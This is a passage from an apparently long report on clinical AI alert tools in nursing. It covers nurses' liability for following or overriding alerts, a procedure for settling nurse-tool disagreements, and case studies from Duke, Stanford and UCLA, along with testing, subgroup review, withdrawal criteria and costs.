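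A developer or hospital could still try to blame the nurse by arguing that the failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the first party's mistake and the injury. AB 2575 would have prohibited this defense when it rested on a clinician's failure to override, so the veto leaves it available. The defense won't always work, because courts generally don't treat a later mistake as superseding if it was foreseeable. A company that sells a tool for urgent decisions can foresee that busy nurses will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

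### Liability for overriding a correct alert

The nurse who examined the man with the new hip and dismissed his sepsis alert took the opposite risk. If he had died of sepsis two days later, the hospital's log would have shown the alert at 10:20 and the dismissal soon afterward, and his family's lawyer could have presented the alert as a warning that the nurse ignored.

The nurse's best defense would be the chart. If the nurse had recorded the new vital signs, the dry wound and the plan to repeat the readings at 11:30, an expert could testify that a careful nurse would have made the same decision. A nurse who had charted only the dismissal would have to describe the examination from memory, perhaps years later. Telling a prescriber about the doubt also helps, because the prescriber then shares responsibility for the decision.

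A nurse who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow the tool even when it is probably wrong. In the earlier example of 181 sepsis alerts, the nurse wasn't worried about 122 of the patients, and 117 of those (96 percent) did not have sepsis. But any lawsuit would probably concern one of the other five, where even a good decision can look careless afterward. Patients who get needless antibiotics are less likely to sue, since most suffer no serious harm and the rest may never connect the harm to the alert. Clinicians told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues who are penalized for overriding AI will rely on it more.

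Licensing boards can discipline a nurse even if nobody sues. National Nurses United and Pennic's account of the American Nurses Association report warn that nurses' licenses could be at risk when AI contributes to a bad outcome. Neither gives an example of a nurse who lost a license this way, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Case law and research offer little guidance. US courts have published few decisions about AI tools in patient care, partly because most malpractice claims end without a judge's written opinion. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI agents and related systems in nursing and found none that evaluated accountability or compensation after an AI error.

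Courts will have to decide how much weight a dismissed alert should carry when most alerts are false. They will also have to decide whether a hospital's protocol sets the standard of care or is only evidence of it, and when a nurse's failure to override relieves a developer of liability. They may also have to consider cases in which the tool gives no alert and a patient is harmed after a low score reassures a nurse who would otherwise have called for help.

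## How a hospital can settle disagreements and learn from them

Staff on a ward have minutes to settle a disagreement about a patient. They can do this without a rule that always favors the nurse or the tool, but they need an agreed procedure for the next half hour. The hospital also needs a way to find out afterward which was right.

### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below is for patients who aren't in obvious danger. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

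| Step | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
| 1. The nurse and the person acting on the tool's output each state their assessment and the grounds for it | Only as part of a larger package at Stanford |
| 2. A named clinician sees the patient within a fixed time | Observational studies only |
| 3. Until then, staff take the action that risks the least harm | Recommended, untested |
| 4. The hospital doesn't penalize a reasoned override | Recommended, untested |
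| 5. The nurse makes a short record of both assessments | In use in some hospitals, effect on patients unknown |
| 6. Reviewers compare the record with the patient's outcome | In use in some hospitals, effect on patients unknown |

The reasons behind each assessment matter because nobody can weigh a score alone against "she doesn't look right." When Duke University Hospital introduced its sepsis tool, physicians asked the nurses who phoned them why the algorithm had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, who helped lead those nurses, in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. She and her colleagues began reading the patient's chart before each call so they could give a clinical reason. Some staff made up their own explanations, and one nurse wrongly believed the software searched the record for keywords.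 A one-page summary of the tool's inputs and the event it predicts would help prevent such mistakes.

The evidence for seeing the patient promptly comes from studies in which clinicians chose whom to see. Scientific American reports that clinicians used a sepsis alert called TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters. Boussina and colleagues write that in an evaluation of TREWS at five sites, fewer patients died when a clinician confirmed the alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 ward patients with an alert, 1,409 of whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours. About 15 of those 1,409 had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the other 1,497. Patients whom clinicians reached late may have differed in other ways. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone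 came, could also have been counted in the group without reassessment, which would raise that group's number of arrests.

The hospital should also name a backup for the clinician nurses are told to call. Nurses at Duke sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. If the named clinician comes and the two still disagree, the bedside nurse needs someone else to call, such as a senior physician or the rapid response team.

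What to do in the meantime depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs a treatment, *D* the harm of waiting for the clinician if the patient does need it, and *T* the harm of the treatment if the patient doesn't. Treating at once does less harm on average when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*T*, or equivalently *p* > *T*/(*D* + *T*)

Suppose, on an invented scale, that taking vital signs needlessly does 1 point of harm and overlooking a deteriorating patient for half an hour does 50. Staff should then take the readings whenever the chance of deterioration is above about 2 percent (1/51). Now suppose that giving a dialysis patient two liters of fluid needlessly does 60 points of harm and delaying needed fluid by half an hour does 20. Staff should then wait unless the chance that the patient needs the fluid is above 75 percent (60/80). Staff won't do this arithmetic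 at the bedside, but the people who write a protocol can do it in advance for common treatments.

A firm deadline for the clinician's visit keeps *D* small. In the New York sepsis study, each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death. If one in ten patients with sepsis dies and one in five alerts is correct, waiting half an hour would add about one death per 2,800 alerts, assuming that the delay itself causes the extra deaths. Treating every patient with an alert immediately would avoid that death, but about 2,240 patients without sepsis would receive antibiotics. Patients in shock, however, shouldn't wait.

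*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends that nurses be able to override a wrong output and raise concerns without fear of professional repercussions, and that hospitals not hold nurses solely accountable for a tool's limitations. The researchers based the framework on a review of 14 publications and their own judgment, and they say its effectiveness still needs testing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge* reports that nurses at Summa Health in Ohio have the final say in interpreting a tool's output and verify it before anyone changes a patient's care.

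A hospital that protects nurses who make reasoned overrides has to define "reasoned," or the protection will also cover careless ones. An override can count as reasoned, even if it turns out to be wrong, when the nurse examined the patient, gave a reason, told a prescriber if the patient's condition or the protocol called for it, and set a time to check again. A nurse who followed the tool after the same checks deserves the same protection.

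The record can be short. For the woman with pneumonia, it might read: "2:45 p.m. Score 12, threshold 18. Nurse worried: one-word answers, clammy since 2:00. Dr. Lee to see by 3:15. Next readings 3:00."

UC San Diego's reply buttons show that nurses will record a response if it takes one click. Nurses there closed only 5.9 percent of COMPOSER alerts without replying. Boussina and colleagues later used the replies to compare treatment times among patients who had sepsis. For an 80-year-old man with typical characteristics, they estimated that antibiotics came 14.5 hours after triage when the nurse had replied "no infection suspected," and 7.7 hours when the nurse had promised to notify the physician. The patients whose nurses suspected no infection may have looked less ill, so the replies didn't necessarily cause the delay. But a hospital can use the replies to find the cases it should review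 first.

### Duke's nurses between the tool and the physician

Duke built Sepsis Watch, a tool that flags patients at risk of sepsis, and has used it in its main emergency department since November 2018. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors patients' sepsis risk on a tablet, where a red card marks a high risk and a black card marks a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis. The nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician in charge. A patient goes on the treatment list only if the physician agrees that sepsis is likely. The nurse then checks that staff complete the treatment steps and writes a standard note in the record.

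In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report that about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 more were at high risk. Before choosing the alert threshold, the team agreed that one nurse could handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour. An early version of the tool let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the team removed that option so that every patient stayed visible.

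*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* draws on interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. Physicians said phone calls got their attention when pop-up alerts didn't, but one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow." A physician also complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, which suggests that its alerts reflected a suspicion the physician already had.

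The nurses learned to group their calls and to avoid calling at the end of a shift. Some also waited for more results before phoning about a high-risk patient, which used up some of the time the early warning had gained. They rarely argued with physicians, and one nurse described accepting it when a physician wasn't worried, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse had only the information on a screen.

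That deference is reasonable for a nurse who hasn't seen the patient, but it means the system doesn't settle disagreements with the bedside nurse, who has seen the patient. At first, the rapid response nurse passed treatment reminders through a charge nurse, but Duke later had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also stopped requiring calls about patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. A hospital copying the arrangement could have the rapid response nurse ask for the bedside nurse's assessment before phoning the physician.

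The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that Duke has doubled its compliance with Medicare's three-hour sepsis bundle since the launch. Sendak and colleagues report that, before the launch, 51 percent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received the whole bundle on time. Twice that figure would be more than 100 percent, so the institute must be using a different measure with a lower starting point.

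Better compliance with Medicare's sepsis measure doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that compliance was associated with sepsis deaths. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes a later study in which compliance appeared to help until researchers accounted for the fact that patients whose care didn't comply were older and had more complicated illnesses.

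### Stanford's joint alert

Stanford's system alerts the nurse and the physician at the same time and prompts them to confer. This addresses a practical problem on its general medicine wards, where a physician team looks after 12 patients on average and up to 20, spread over several wards, while a nurse spends most of the day on one, according to the study's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. Ron Li, the physician who led the evaluation, described the intervention as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened" in an interview for *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024).

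The evaluation, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, covered 9,938 patients on four wards between January 2021 and November 2022. The researchers couldn't randomize patients, so they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold of 65. Two patients whose highest scores are 64.9 and 65.0 are almost equally ill, but only the second triggers an alert. If patients just above the threshold do better, the alert and what follows it are the likely reason.

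Among 963 patients within 7 points of the threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share who needed a rapid response call, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. Armitage gives this as a "10.4% decrease," which would be a much smaller effect. If 40 of every 100 patients just below the threshold had one of these events, a fall of 10.4 percentage points would leave about 30, while a 10.4 percent decrease would leave about 36.

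The researchers checked their result by running the same analysis on patients whose scores no clinician had seen, and found no significant difference at the threshold. But the plausible range for the main result is 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the result was no longer statistically significant. The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Staff may already recognize that patients with much higher scores are ill, and patients with much lower scores have little to gain.

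The death rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower, with a range from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because it counts every rapid response call and move to intensive care as a bad outcome. But in the CONCERN trial, moves to intensive care rose while deaths fell. At Stanford, patients may have needed less help because staff treated them earlier, or staff may have called for help less readily because they felt the huddle had dealt with the problem. The first explanation seems more likely, but the figures on deaths are too imprecise to rule out the second.

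The study also evaluated the score, the alert and the huddle together. Its analysis doesn't separate patients whose nurse agreed with the alert from those whose nurse didn't, so it is better evidence for having the two clinicians talk than for any particular way of resolving a disagreement.

### UCLA's yearly check of its workload scores

In 2021, UCLA Health introduced software that scores how much work each patient requires. UCLA Health asks nurses every year whether the scores are right. In early 2024, nurses ranked their patients from most to least demanding and reported the software's score for each one. The counts come from UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool*, and the last column is calculated from them.

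| Type of unit | Surveys | Mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 209 | 29 | 14% |
| Medical, surgical and pediatric | 1,210 | 140 | 12% |
| Perinatal | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 1,467 | 174 | 12% |

The software passed the nursing department's benchmark of 80 percent agreement. Even at a mismatch rate of 12 percent, a nurse with five patients would see at least one mismatch on 47 percent of shifts (1 − 0.88⁵), if mismatches occur independently. It therefore isn't surprising that 69 percent of nurses in the National Nurses United survey reported them.

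UCLA then had 26 volunteer nurses read the charts of mismatched patients to find out why the mismatches occurred. They returned at most 112 of the 174 cases. The reviewers found late or missing charting, medications and transfusions that had already finished, no entries for psychosocial care or care management, and patients who had just arrived or left. These causes, identified by the hospital's own review, resemble the complaints that Kaiser nurses made through their union.

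Agreement was 98 percent in the first year and just under 90 percent in 2024. Ida Anderson, a nursing director, thinks nurses have noticed more kinds of work that the software should count. The software may also fit current practice less well than it did in 2021. Both figures are probably too high because of automation bias, which UCLA could reduce by asking nurses for the ranking before they look at the scores.

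### A review of 200 disagreements

A hospital could review sepsis alerts and deterioration scores in a similar way. Suppose it collects every recorded disagreement over three months, counts each patient once, and checks who deteriorated within 24 hours. The figures are invented.

| | Only the tool alarmed | Only the nurse was worried |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 150 | 50 |
| Deteriorated | 9 | 12 |
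| Rate | 6% | 24% |
| Plausible range | 3–11% | 14–37% |

The nurse's assessment was right for 153 of the 200 patients, including 141 who stayed stable and hadn't worried the nurse and 12 who deteriorated as the nurse feared. But the hospital should still expect nurses to pay attention to alerts, because only the tool had flagged 9 of the 21 patients who deteriorated.

A rate of 6 percent means nurses would examine about 17 patients for each one in danger. At ten minutes each, that takes a little under three hours, which is worthwhile. Starting antibiotics or fluids for all 17 would be hard to justify. To decide whether to raise the alert threshold, reviewers should look at how far above it the nine patients scored. If 60 of the 150 patients scored barely above the threshold and only one of those 60 deteriorated, raising it slightly would remove 60 alarms but miss that one patient. Before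 raising it, reviewers would also have to check the patients about whom the nurse and the tool agreed, because some of those alerts would disappear too, and the nurse may have become worried only because of the alert.

A rate of 24 percent is a strong reason to let nurses call the rapid response team on worry alone. Lowering the tool's threshold might do little for these patients. If only three of the 12 had scores just below it, the hospital might get 200 more alarms to catch three people. The reasons the nurses gave would be more useful. If nurses recorded new confusion for seven of the 12, the hospital could make confusion a reason to call by itself, and check whether nurses can chart it where the tool can read it.

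Treatment given after a nurse's call or a tool's alert distorts both rates. Suppose that physicians who came because of a nurse's worry prevented deterioration in six of the 50 patients. Without treatment, 18 would have deteriorated, or 36 percent. Examinations after an alert might have prevented five cases among the 150, which would make the untreated rate 14 in 150, or 9 percent. Calls can also raise the rate. If four of the 12 patients were moved to intensive care only as a precaution, eight truly deteriorated, or 16 percent. Reviewers should therefore judge from the chart whether each patient needed urgent treatment, without knowing whether the nurse or the tool raised the alarm, as reviewers did at the Mayo Clinic.

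The 24 percent is probably also too high for all worries, recorded or not, since nurses are more likely to record strong worries than faint ones. Neither column includes patients who deteriorated when the nurse was not worried and the tool had not raised an alert. To find them, the hospital has to review the 24 hours before every unplanned move to intensive care and every unexpected death.

The hospital should share the results of the review with the people involved. Physicians at Duke asked to hear about septic patients they had missed and the tool had caught, and Sendak and colleagues found that individual cases persuaded frontline clinicians more than statistics did. Nurses should also hear about their own cases. Managers shouldn't use the review to rate individual nurses, because nurses would then stop recording their disagreements.

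### Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

For three months before launch, Duke ran Sepsis Watch on real patients without showing the scores to the staff caring for them. To check the threshold, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to contact the patient's team if someone needed immediate help. Fifty cases are enough to reveal a badly wrong threshold but too few to fine-tune one. If 10 of the 50 alerts had been correct, the true share of correct alerts could plausibly have been from 11 to 33 percent.

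A silent test is also the best chance to measure disagreements, because the score can't yet influence nurses. If nurses rate their worry each shift, the hospital will know before launch how often they differ from the tool and which tends to be right on each ward.

Nurses should help choose the tool as well as test it. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* advises involving nursing leaders in purchasing and bedside nurses in design and pilot testing. Becker's Hospital Review reports that nursing informatics teams at Cook County Health in Chicago ask how a model performs in their own patients and whether it reduces duplicate documentation. They could also ask whether it performs better than what the ward already has. NEWS is free, and it did better than Epic's index in a comparison by Edelson and colleagues, who called for more transparency and oversight of such tools. At Duke, nurses helped design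 Sepsis Watch's screens and workflow over two years, and one of them was the first person to use it on a shift.

Hospitals have less evidence to guide them when they design the oversight itself. In *NAIL-G*, Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026) propose that nursing organizations learn from AI incidents, audit how staff use AI and analyze its effects on equity. They built their framework from 14 existing guidance documents, which one researcher selected, and present it as a basis for later testing.

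### Checking results by patient group

A tool can perform acceptably on average and still regularly miss patients in one group. In the invented review, suppose that 15 of the 50 patients whom only the nurse was worried about needed an interpreter, and that six of those 15 deteriorated (40 percent), compared with six of the other 35 (17 percent). With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to read those six charts immediately and collect more cases.

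Hospitals should run the same comparison by race, sex, age, type of ward and time of day, and also for patients whom only the tool flagged. If nurses dismiss alerts more often for one group and those patients deteriorate more often afterward, the problem is how staff respond, and changing the tool won't fix it. Pooling data from several quarters, or from several hospitals that use the same version of the tool, would give more reliable results for small groups.

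### When to withdraw a tool

A decision like UC Davis's to drop the BioButton is easier if the hospital sets its conditions before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. Reasonable conditions for withdrawing a tool, or returning it to silent mode, include:

- The share of correct alerts stays well below the result of the local test for two quarters in a row.
- The tool misses far more patients in one group than in others, and the developer can't correct it.
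- The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes how staff chart, and nobody has repeated the test.
- After a year, patients do no better than they would have without the tool.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. Boussina and colleagues estimated that COMPOSER reduced deaths among patients with sepsis at UC San Diego by 1.9 percentage points, from an expected 11.4 percent to 9.5 percent. But the rate before COMPOSER was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis who received treatment. A health system with results like these should evaluate each hospital separately. Showing alerts on some wards and hiding them on others for a few months would measure the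 tool's effect more clearly than comparing death rates before and after its introduction.

Someone on duty also needs the authority to switch a tool off the same day if it malfunctions. Duke's system was available 99.34 percent of the time during its six-month pilot, so it was unavailable for about 29 hours. Wards need a fallback for when a tool is unavailable, such as using NEWS and asking nurses which patients worry them. The same fallback would work if the hospital withdrew the tool permanently.

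### What the procedure costs

Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees. Much of that time went into building the software. A hospital that buys a tool skips that work but still has to test the tool and train staff.

The daily workload depends mostly on the number of alerts. If a Duke nurse spent ten minutes on each of the 21 patients a day, screening would take three and a half hours, and that nurse also has to answer emergencies around the hospital. At Stanford, 771 patients reached the threshold over 22 months, or just over one a day across up to four wards, which is a manageable number of huddles. Nurses at UC San Diego each received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. A ward with several alerts per nurse per shift couldn't follow the procedure properly, and its hospital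 should reduce the number of alerts before adding any steps.

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes per case, reviewing 200 disagreements a quarter takes them 100 hours between them, or about eight hours a week. The hospital can roughly halve this by reviewing only a third of the patients who stayed well after an alert, while still reviewing every patient who deteriorated and every patient only the nurse was worried about. Reviewers need paid time. At UCLA, volunteers reviewed the charts and did not return at least a third of the cases.

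Extra documentation could undermine the procedure even though it takes little time in total. At one minute each, 200 records take just over three hours a quarter across the whole hospital. But a nurse who has to justify every dismissed alert in writing may find it quicker to follow the tool, and more than half of nurses in the Black Book poll already had to write extra notes to explain exceptions. A reply button is enough for an ordinary false alarm. Staff should complete the fuller record only when people disagree about what to do next, and the hospital should drop an existing form or entry to offset the added work.
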